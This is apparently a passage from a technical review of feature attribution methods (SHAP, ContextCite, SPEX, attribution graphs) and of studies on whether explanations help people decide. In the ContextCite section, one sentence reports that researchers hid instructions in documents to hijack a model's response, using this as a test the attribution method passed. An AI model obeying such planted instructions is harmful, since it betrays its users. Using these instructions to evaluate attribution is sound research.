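Each coalition has to be checked for sufficiency, and the difficulty depends on the model. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) reviews progress on the related task of finding one minimal sufficient set. Fast exact algorithms exist for single decision trees and for classifiers whose output never falls as a feature rises. For random forests and boosted trees, the task is hard in theory but manageable in practice. For neural networks, the methods available up to 2022 were too slow to be practical.

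For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues' software, nuSHAP, therefore checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. A coalition counts as sufficient if no case in the sample shares the input's values for those features but has a different prediction. This makes the check fast but limits the guarantee to the sample. If the sample is the training data and an applicant's exact income and exact collateral are each unique in it, no other case can show that either feature is insufficient. Each feature then counts as sufficient by itself and gets a score of 0.5, whatever the model does. Conditional SHAP has the same problem when it relies on exact matches.

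Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and the SHAP software on ten tabular datasets and one of handwritten digits, using 50 cases from each table and 20 digits. They gave nuSHAP the same samples that SHAP had used. Their measure of agreement runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three features. Average agreement was 0 for the digits and 0.2 or less for several of the tables, but about 0.7 and 0.84 for the two datasets with single decision trees. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools, but the results are too varied to support that. Low agreement also does not show that SHAP computed its own quantity badly, since the two tools are designed to measure different things.

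### When is it safe to drop a feature?

Scientists often average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with the smallest averages. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative values for different people from cancelling, but it doesn't prevent cancellation within a single person's value, as happened to x1 in the tree.

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a trained model can depend on a feature even if the feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly zero for every case in the data. A small average marginal SHAP value therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. The paper's example uses data that lie on a ring, but four equally common cases are enough. The numbers in brackets in the table are the model's outputs for combinations of feature values that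 never occur in the data.

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 | x2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x1 = 0** | (−3) | 1 | (−3) |
| **x1 = 1** | 0 | (0) | 0 |
| **x1 = 2** | (3) | −1 | (3) |

The SHAP value of x1 is zero for all four real cases, but computing the model's output for real cases requires knowing x1. When x2 is 1, the output is 1 if x1 is 0 and −1 if x1 is 2. SHAP attributes this entire difference to x2, although x2 is the same in both cases.

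The outputs in brackets make this possible. For the case (0, 1), setting x1 to 0 before x2 is known lowers the average output from 0 to −1, because of the two values of −3. Setting it to 0 after x2 is known raises the average from 0 to 1. The effects on real and impossible cases cancel exactly.

To solve this problem, Bhattacharjee and colleagues examine the impossible combinations too. They proved that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of values that the features take separately, the model does not depend on that feature for any of those combinations. The example does not meet this stricter condition, because the SHAP value of x1 at (0, 0) is −2.

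To apply the remedy, an analyst shuffles each column of the data independently, runs KernelSHAP on the shuffled table and averages the absolute SHAP values. The software needs no changes. Shuffling breaks the correlations between features, so the new rows include combinations of values that were not in the original data.

The guarantee is weaker when the average is small but not zero. Suppose the model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's average absolute SHAP value on the shuffled distribution is at most ε. Then some function that does not use the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²·ε. A constant function can always achieve an error of 0.25 or less, so with ten features the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0025. For KernelSHAP on a finite sample, the bound also includes a term for sampling error. This bound holds even if KernelSHAP's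 results are far from the exact SHAP values, which is unusual for a KernelSHAP result.

This bound limits the average error over shuffled rows. If real cases make up only a small part of the shuffled distribution, the replacement function could be much less accurate for them. The theorem also proves that a suitable replacement exists but doesn't identify it, so an analyst who sets the discarded feature to its average may do worse.

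Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend other methods to anyone whose main aim is to select features, and offer theirs as a correction for people who already use SHAP for this. Their results concern the trained function, not the effect of retraining without a feature. A new model may recover the same information from a correlated feature that the old one hardly used.

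## Do these methods work on language models?

To attribute a language model's answer to parts of its input, an analyst has to decide what counts as a feature, which number represents the answer, and how to remove text. The formulas are the same as for a loan application, but there are far more coalitions, and evaluating each one means running a large model.

### Turning text into features

A feature can be a token (a word or piece of a word that the model processes as one unit), a sentence or a whole document. Larger features mean fewer coalitions. A 98-sentence article has about 3 × 10²⁹ coalitions if each sentence is a feature, while a 500-word review has about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ if each word is a feature. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to prompts of 15–24 sentences and runs the model on at most 1,000 coalitions.

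Another way to score sentences is to average their tokens' scores, as *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does. The average can differ from the effect of removing the whole sentence. If a sentence gives an amount in both figures and words, deleting one may not change the model's output because the other remains, but deleting the sentence removes both.

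For a classifier, the analyst can use the model's output for one class as the score. For generated text, the analyst usually keeps the original response and calculates its probability given the edited input. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the text before it. The score depends on the exact wording, so it can fall even if the model would have given the same answer in other words.

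Removing a word can also change what the remaining words mean. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Hiding "never" turns the praise into criticism, so the model responds to a new claim as well as to missing information. *SPEX* replaces hidden words with a mask token, while other methods delete them. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats the hidden token as unknown, so it could be anything in the vocabulary. Removing whole sentences does less damage to grammar, but may leave an "it" with nothing to refer to. These are all forms of the problem marginal SHAP has with tables, where it tests the model on unrealistic inputs.

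### ContextCite, a sparse linear surrogate

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, attribute a response to the sentences of the documents that the model was given. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a random subset of the sentences, giving every possible subset the same chance, and delete the rest.
2. Calculate the probability p of the original response given the shortened text, and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Probabilities cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, which makes them awkward for a linear model to predict.
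3. Repeat this for a few dozen subsets.
4. Fit a linear surrogate to the log-odds with lasso. The surrogate's weights are the attributions.

If zi is 1 when sentence i is present and 0 when it is absent, the last step minimises

Σ [log-odds − (b + w1·z1 + … + wd·zd)]² + λ · Σ |wi|

The first sum runs over the sampled subsets, and λ sets the strength of the lasso penalty. Ordinary regression needs at least as many samples as weights, but lasso can work with fewer if most of the true weights are close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a generated statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, they fitted 98 weights from 32 subsets, and two sentences accounted for most of the response.

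Unlike LIME, ContextCite does not favour samples close to the full text, so a typical sample lacks half the sentences. With enough samples and no penalty, a sentence's weight would be its Banzhaf value, the average change in log-odds from adding it to a random selection of the others. Unlike the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value counts every coalition equally and does not satisfy efficiency.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. With 32 subsets, it matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and removing one sentence at a time. One test deletes sentences at random, adds up the weights of those that remain, and checks whether these totals rank the deletions in the same order as the model's actual probabilities. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) repeated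 this test on three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, and found rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.97 for ContextCite.

Those figures are high, but ContextCite is fitted to random deletions and the test uses them too. Trinh and colleagues instead removed only the passage each method scored highest. For one of the models, removing AttriBoT's top passage lowered the log-probability 1.6 to 2 times as much as removing ContextCite's. AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing one passage at a time, and Trinh and colleagues point out that each method tends to do well on the test that resembles its own calculation.

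A more independent check uses text whose influence is known. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to hijack the model's response, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

### Repeated facts and facts the model already knows

Planted instructions are an easy case because nothing else in the documents would have the same effect. Suppose a language model is given a loan file and writes that the applicant's collateral supports £10,000. The probability of that statement is 0.9 if the figure appears anywhere in the file and 0.1 otherwise, so the log-odds are 2.2 or −2.2. If one sentence contains the figure, its weight in an unpenalised surrogate is 4.4. If two sentences contain it, each gets 2.2, because adding one matters only in the half of the samples that lack the other. With three copies, each gets 1.1. Shapley values would be 2.2 each for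 two copies and about 1.5 each for three, so they would still add up to 4.4. With two or more copies, removing one at a time would give each a score of zero.

Long documents often state the same fact more than once. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long reports, papers and slide decks. In their main test sample, 19.5% of questions depended on a fact that also appeared outside the place the benchmark marked as its source. They then ran ContextCite, with 128 deletions per question, on a separate set of 157 facts, 59 of which had copies. The marked passage's best rank averaged 2.7 for facts without copies and 13.0 for facts with them. When there were copies, the marked passage got about a third of the usual score, though all the copies together got about as much as a single source normally would.

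Four models also answered the same questions again with passages hidden. When only the marked passage was hidden, 76–94% of previously correct answers stayed correct, compared with 20–53% when every known copy was hidden. For the most capable model tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, the figure fell from 94% to 53%. These percentages come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, all chosen because a copy was present, so they show how badly the test can fail but not how often it fails in ordinary use.

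If a model already learned a fact in training, deleting the sentence that states it may hardly affect the response. Trinh and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then built 1,987 questions, each with three passages from those texts and three from a collection left out of the fine-tuning. They adapted ContextCite and three other methods to label each passage as already learned or new. The best accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

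Fine-tuning also changed which passages ranked highest. Agreement between the original and fine-tuned models' rankings was 0.34–0.56, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and two random orderings of six passages average about 0.33. Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model has learned the same material.

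Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the text that caused a response, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports it. Their scores measure contributive attribution. A sentence that repeats information the model learned in training may support the response without having caused it, so a lower score can be correct. Someone checking the response may then discard supporting evidence because its score is low.

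### SPEX and interactions between words

A linear surrogate has no way to represent "never fails", because the effect of each word depends on the other. SPEX, the method that Kang and colleagues developed, includes interactions. It writes the output for a coalition S as a sum with one coefficient, F(T), for every set of features T:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| · F(T)

The coefficient F(T) is added if S contains an even number of the features in T and subtracted if it contains an odd number. For the cautious lender's four offers, the coefficients are 2 for the empty set, −0.5 for income, 1 for collateral and −0.5 for the pair. With both features present, the sum is 2 + 0.5 − 1 − 0.5, which gives the offer of 1. A feature's Shapley value is −2 times the sum of F(T)/|T| over the sets that contain it and have an odd number of members. The pair has an even number, so its coefficient is left out, and the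 Shapley values are +1 for income and −2 for collateral, the same values as before.

There are as many coefficients as coalitions, so the method can work only if nearly all the coefficients are close to zero. Kang and colleagues choose the coalitions so that they can calculate the totals of large groups of coefficients from the model's outputs. If a group contains only one large coefficient, its total is close to that coefficient. To find out which features the coefficient belongs to, they switch selected features on or off and run the model again. The coefficient's sign changes in a pattern that depends on its features. They choose the switches using an error-correcting code, like those used to send messages over noisy lines, so they can still identify the features despite small disturbances from other coefficients.

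On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX predicted the models' outputs for randomly masked texts up to about 20% better than methods that assign one number to each feature. For one question about a 128-sentence text, its top three-sentence interaction matched the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. SHAP predicts outputs for random masks very badly, but Shapley values are not designed for that task. Random masks usually hide about half the features, and the Shapley kernel gives coalitions of that size the least weight.

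Kang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini on an altered version of the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, in which the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed more of the error to the two uses of "trolley" than to any other words, while SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words: both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". The researchers suggest that the model was relying on the original puzzle. The interaction fits that explanation, but rewording the puzzle to avoid those four words would test it more directly.

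SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for a text with 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this roughly tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a group of words has a large coefficient, smaller groups within it usually do too. Gradient-boosted trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the language model's output from the mask, then calculates the coefficients from the trees. Its predictions were about 15–25% better than those of a lasso surrogate. The largest number of runs they tested still works out to about 5,300 for 100 features and 37,000 for 512, whereas 32 can be enough for ContextCite.

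*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents ProxySHAP, which also starts with boosted trees but calculates Shapley interactions from them much faster. It can then estimate the interactions in the trees' prediction errors and add them as a correction. Across 54 datasets of tables, text, images and graphs, ProxySHAP was more accurate than ProxySPEX. The correction helped mainly with fewer than 30 features and could make estimates worse for longer inputs. The researchers calculated exact answers, which requires running every coalition, only for problems with up to 25 features, so a long text read by a large language model usually has no exact value to compare with the estimate.

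### Attribution graphs and the frozen model

Other methods attribute an output to features inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features chosen from thousands, many of which people can interpret. A transcoder uses similar features to imitate what one of the model's feed-forward layers does to its input. In 2025, Anthropic introduced cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also contribute directly to later layers, as *CLT-Forge* (2026) recounts, and used them to build attribution graphs. These show how the active features for one prompt influence each other and the output. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines the attribution from feature s to a later feature t as

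A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the first feature is and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection between them.

The original model has no such fixed weight, because attention layers mix information from different tokens in proportions that depend on the text, and normalisation layers divide activity by a measure of its spread, which also varies with the text. The analyst therefore runs the prompt once, records the attention proportions and the divisors, and keeps them constant. The analyst also replaces the feed-forward layers with transcoders and adds a constant to correct each transcoder's error on this prompt. The frozen model then gives the same output as the original, and everything between one feature and the next is linear.

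The attributions are exact for the frozen model because it is linear, so there are no interactions to divide among the inputs. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SHAP with a reference of zero would all give the same numbers.

The cautious lender's rule can be treated the same way. It equals a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2, where a is 1 if income is the smaller amount and 0 if collateral is. For the applicant with (5, 1), a is 0. Freezing a at 0 leaves the rule x2, which attributes the whole offer of 1 to collateral. This attribution is exact for the frozen rule, but it omits why collateral was chosen, which also depends on income.

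Attention proportions also determine which information gets through. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) acknowledges that the graph's direct effects do not include a feature's influence on attention. If a model answers correctly because it attended to the right name, the graph can show what information the model took from that name but not why the model attended to it.

The added constants can also hide poor transcoders, because they guarantee a match on one prompt however much of the original calculation the transcoders miss. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) replaced the feed-forward layers of an image model with transcoders. Performance stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer across the whole image. To find out whether a graph describes the original model, researchers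 have to change a feature in that model and measure the result.

### SHAP on sparse-autoencoder features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP this way in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features at one layer. They trained two classifiers, or probes, to tell from these features whether a film review was positive. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. After using SHAP to explain the probes' outputs, they raised individual features or set them to zero inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

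The main test compared the average SHAP value of each of 116 features over 2,000 sentences with the effect of raising that feature. The sizes of the averages and effects were weakly correlated, with rank correlations of 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the neural one. The signs of the averages did not predict the direction of the effects, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. When the researchers repeated the test with ten random samples of 20 features, no result remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For the neural probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input agreed with each other much better, at 0.42–0.80, than any of them did with the measured effects.

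The average SHAP values failed to predict direction, but this is little evidence against SHAP because they could hardly have succeeded. Swapping the explained input and the reference reverses the sign of every SHAP value. For the cautious lender, explaining (5, 1) against (2, 4) gives (1, −2), and swapping them gives (−1, 2). So positive and negative values cancel on average if the explained inputs and the references come from the same population. Xie and Al-Moubayed drew both from the same set of reviews, so the signs of their averages mostly reflect which reviews happened to be drawn. The linear probe's weights predicted direction fairly well, with a correlation of 0.41.

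SHAP values for single sentences avoid this cancellation. In a test on 100 sentences, limited to active features, their correlations with the direction of the effects were 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one. The averaged values did much worse, at −0.31 and −0.44. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that explanations of single sentences preserve information about direction, though the correlations are still very low. Once inactive features were excluded, single-sentence values were no better than averaged ones at capturing the size of the effects.

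Some of the mismatch may come from the probes. SHAP explained how a probe used the features, while the interventions measured how GPT-2 used them, and the two may differ. The SHAP values for the linear probe are exact, so calculation errors cannot explain the low correlations in that case.

The last test used 100 pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. When the researchers added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature whose activity had changed above one whose activity had not 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the figure was 52%, about the same as guessing, although GPT-2's output shifted in the expected direction for 77% of these pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect.

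## Do people make better judgements with these explanations?

Even an accurate attribution may not help the person who reads it. Researchers measure at least four things: whether people like an explanation, whether it helps them predict the model's output, whether it helps them catch the model's mistakes, and whether it improves their own decisions.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko found in 2014 that Shapley-based explanations helped people predict a model's output, according to Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy's *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019). But in later experiments, neither this ability nor people's ratings of an explanation predicted how well they did a real task, according to Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues' *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022).

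To measure what an explanation adds, a study also needs people who see only the prediction. In a study by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists anticipated low blood oxygen from surgical records better with a system that included SHAP than they did unaided. As Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, the system's predictions alone may have produced the gain.

### Agreement with human intuition

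The paper that introduced SHAP included a user study. Lundberg and Lee described simple rules to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to divide the credit for a result. In the first rule, a patient's sickness score is 5 with only fever or only cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. Thirty people divided the credit for a score of 2. In the second, three men together earned a dollar for each question the top scorer got right. They got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, and 52 people divided the $5 among them.

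Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide a sickness score of 2 between two symptoms, and a $5 profit among three men. The Shapley values are 1 for each symptom, and $3, $2 and $0 for the three men. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

This is evidence that SHAP divides credit in a way that people find natural when they already know the rule. The published results give only the most common answer to each question, so we can't tell how many people chose it. In ordinary use, people also have to do the reverse and work out what an unfamiliar model does from its attributions. This can go wrong with the sickness score, where each symptom gets +1 but curing either one would raise this patient's score from 2 to 5.

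### Data scientists and students

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in the data for an income-prediction model and watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine the model. Five participants used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model with its own charts. On average, participants found 2.5 of six problems, although they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some used the charts to explain away suspicious patterns. For example, one SHAP user concluded that all was good with the age variable because a test of means agreed with SHAP.

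In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, those who saw SHAP charts answered factual questions about their charts less accurately and reported more mental effort than those who saw the additive model's charts. About half the participants saw false charts, in which the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. The study is good evidence of misreading and over-trust, but it had no group without explanations, so it could not test whether the charts made people's judgements better or worse.

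Weerts and colleagues compared people's judgements of a model's predictions with and without SHAP explanations. In their first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model was right to predict that certain people earned more than $50,000. They saw each of ten cases with the model's confidence score, and then again with a SHAP explanation added. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points. A second experiment, with 57 participants and a model of school mathematics results, also found no significant effect, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one.

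SHAP changed what people paid attention to. For one pupil in the second experiment, 11 of 29 participants with SHAP mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of 20 without it. This extra attention did not measurably improve their answers.

### Fraud analysts

Explanations did not clearly improve the judgements of professional fraud analysts in one small study. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three analysts review online purchases. The analysts first saw only the transaction, then also the model's risk score, and finally also an explanation listing six features. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, which implements the older Saabas method. The analysts were most accurate without any help from the model. Their accuracy fell from 62% to 51% when they also saw the score and rose to 60% when SHAP explanations were added,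 but that rise was not statistically significant.

Half of those transactions were fraudulent, far more than the analysts would normally see. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts at the actual fraud rate of 15%. They let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as in their normal work, and measured lost revenue as well as accuracy. They also tested fake explanations, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

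| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Seconds, first study | Accuracy, second study | Revenue lost, second study | Seconds, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Transaction and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| … with SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| … with LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
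| … with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| … with random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| … with irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

"Revenue lost" is a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned, and missed fraud counts more heavily towards it than blocked sales. The times in the second study include ten minutes for each case that an analyst passed on.

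No explanation significantly improved on the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down. The fake explanations did about as well as the real ones. Yet the analysts said they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with only the score. With SHAP they were sure of 27%, which was not a significant increase.

With three analysts and about 75 frauds per condition, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the times. Still, the second study does not support the apparent benefit in the first.

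### Recent evidence, mainly from medicine

There is little newer evidence of this kind from finance, but a good deal from medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but had a less clear effect on their decisions. For example, 35 neurosurgeons grading brain tumours were 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction alone and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The review found more signs that explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts improved decisions.

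SHAP can make clinicians more willing to follow a system's advice. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested this with 63 surgeons and physicians, who decided on blood products for patients before surgery. It measured how far they moved towards the system's recommendation, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). Among senior staff, the average was 0.34 with the recommendation alone, 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with SHAP plus a clinical explanation. Greater acceptance is an improvement only when the advice is good, and the study did not measure whether the decisions were more accurate.

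*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a study of 76 dermatologists. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without melanoma, from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7%. The gain was statistically significant, although 20 of the dermatologists did worse with explanations. The explanations imitated a dermatologist's reasoning, so the result does not apply directly to SHAP or LIME.

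In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, Xuhai Xu and colleagues compared several aids to diagnosing skin conditions. The aids were a prediction with only a confidence score, similar images, heat maps, and explanations written by a language model, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. The written explanations did not significantly improve physicians' accuracy over the prediction alone, but physicians became better at judging when their own diagnoses were right, as DHInsights reports. This could be valuable if it leads them to seek a second opinion when they need one.

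Outside medicine, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two controlled studies of people classifying texts. In the deception-detection study, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved accuracy. The paper also estimated that people who made the best possible use of explanations could improve on the prediction alone by roughly 10% at spotting deception and 15% at judging sentiment.

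The broadest evidence covers only generative AI and excludes the simple predictive models that SHAP often explains. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 papers and found that people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. The gain was larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation, but those studies also differed in other ways, so the explanations may not have caused the difference. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone.

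### Why the results are mixed

Most people in these studies needed to know whether a prediction was right, and attributions contain little information about that. Suppose an employee of the cautious lender has to approve the offer of 1. The SHAP values of +1 and −2 describe how the rule gave 1 instead of 2, but they don't show whether the collateral valuation is out of date or the applicant is likely to repay. The fraud results are consistent with this, as real explanations did no better than fake ones.

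*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a similar mismatch. A team building a system to predict cerebral palsy in infants expected clinicians to need SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM, but the clinicians were content with a graph of the system's predictions for each five-second window. They used the graph even when they disagreed with the system, as when it put one infant's risk at 76% and they judged the risk to be low. This is evidence that the clinicians found the graph useful, but it doesn't establish that the graph made them more accurate.

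Misreading the explanations is another cause. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff strongly supported SHAP, but one clinician said they did not know what a SHAP value was. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* found that 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed SHAP explanations of their schedules, and that nurses who used them more tended to be more satisfied, but it did not test whether the nurses understood them. Better presentation may help, since *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), which compared SHAP with simpler occlusion explanations, found that format mattered more than content for comprehension and trust. But misreading is unlikely to be the only cause, because Weerts and colleagues' participants had basic training in explanation methods and still did no better with SHAP.

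The evidence for information overload is weaker. *From Continuous Predictors to Clinical Thresholds* (2026) argues that explanations add to clinicians' mental load when they don't fit how clinicians reason, and the fraud analysts did slow down. But the undergraduates who judged incomes from five features reported almost the same effort with SHAP (4.8 on a nine-point scale) as without it (4.7). Overload may depend on how many features people must consider and how quickly they must decide.

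The evidence gives more support to the idea that people use explanations to confirm what they already believe. The undergraduates took an intuitive explanation as evidence that the prediction was correct, and the cardiovascular staff praised SHAP for matching their clinical experience. When explanation methods disagreed, practitioners often chose the explanation that fitted their intuition. This is risky because a model can give sensible-looking weight to the right features and still be wrong. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* warns that persuasive explanations of incorrect advice can create unwarranted trust, which researchers call the "white box paradox".

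Explanations may also fail because people do not look at them more closely when the AI's advice is unsafe. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) found that physicians looked longer at unsafe AI recommendations than at safe ones, but paid no more attention to the explanations. The physicians' ratings of how useful the explanations were also did not match how much they looked at them.

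### Finding faults during development

Developers are better placed to use attributions, because they know where the data came from and can change the model to test a suspicion. In a well-known demonstration from the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

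Snow is easy to recognise in a highlighted patch, and the students had already seen the predictions once. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a harder test. The researchers asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Some classifiers relied on a spurious signal that the researchers had added to the training images. They warned only some participants about such signals.

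Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty classifiers a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw only predictions. The maps made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifiers. With a warning, the median for SmoothGrad was still 3. Only TCAV, which tests whether a model uses a concept the user named in advance, brought the median down to 2.

In automated tests, Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution maps could highlight a hospital tag even when the model did not rely on it, so a suspicious map needs checking. Automated tests by Bilodeau and colleagues also gave poor results for finding spurious features. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may help to detect unknown signals, but people might not notice a difference that a computer can measure.

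Coding errors in tables can be easier to recognise. Kaur and colleagues replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a program might do when values are missing. The model's predictions jumped at that age, and 4 of the 11 data scientists noticed the problem. The data scientists had charts of how age affected the model's predictions across many people, which make such a jump much easier to see than one person's attributions. When the researchers asked for ways to improve the model based on explanations of 20 misclassified people, 8 of the 11 recognised that this was too little information.

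Data leaks, in which the training data include information that would be unavailable when the model makes a real prediction, are another reasonable target. Suppose a lender trains a model to predict default, using data that include the number of debt-collection letters each borrower received. The lender sends those letters only after a borrower has fallen behind, so a new applicant would have none. If that feature had the largest SHAP value in many cases, a developer who knew how the lender used the letters would quickly suspect a leak. The developer could then remove the column and retrain the model to see how much of its accuracy had depended on the leak. Checking a false alarm would take only the time needed for this test, so SHAP could be useful here even if many of the suspicions it raised were wrong.

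## Which question does each method answer?

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research in philosophy and psychology and concluded that an explanation answers the question "Why P rather than Q?", where P (the fact) is what happened and Q (the foil) is what the person expected instead. In one of Miller's examples, the question is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because heat would be a reason for doing either.

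A foil also shortens the answer. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider", it is enough to mention the six legs. A full explanation would also have to cover the eyes, wings and lack of a stinger, since bees and flies have six legs too. Some philosophers reply that not every why-question has a foil, and that people sometimes just want to know how an event came about. But when a refused loan applicant asks why, the obvious foil is approval.

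### A reference is a choice of contrast

In a SHAP explanation, the reference is the foil. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argued that the person asking should therefore choose it deliberately instead of accepting the software's default. For example, if a grading program gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants it compared with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay submitted.

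The reference is usually the whole dataset, so each prediction is compared with the average prediction, even if nobody received that average. The cautious lender offered each of its 100 past applicants 1, 2 or 4, and the average was 1.6.

Suppose this lender refuses any loan below £30,000 (a value of 3). Only five past applicants qualified, all with the values (5, 4). The table gives the marginal SHAP values for the applicant with (5, 1) under each of four possible references.

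| Reference | Average offer | Income | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 past applicants | 1.6 | +0.45 | −1.05 |
| The 5 approved applicants | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| All 100, with every income set to 5 | 2.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| The 50 who really had an income of 5 | 1.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

The second row answers "Why was I refused when they were approved?" The last two rows hold income fixed, which suits an applicant who cannot change it. The third row compares the applicant with hypothetical people who have the same income but collateral drawn from the whole population. The fourth compares the applicant with people who actually have that income, most of whom have equally poor collateral.

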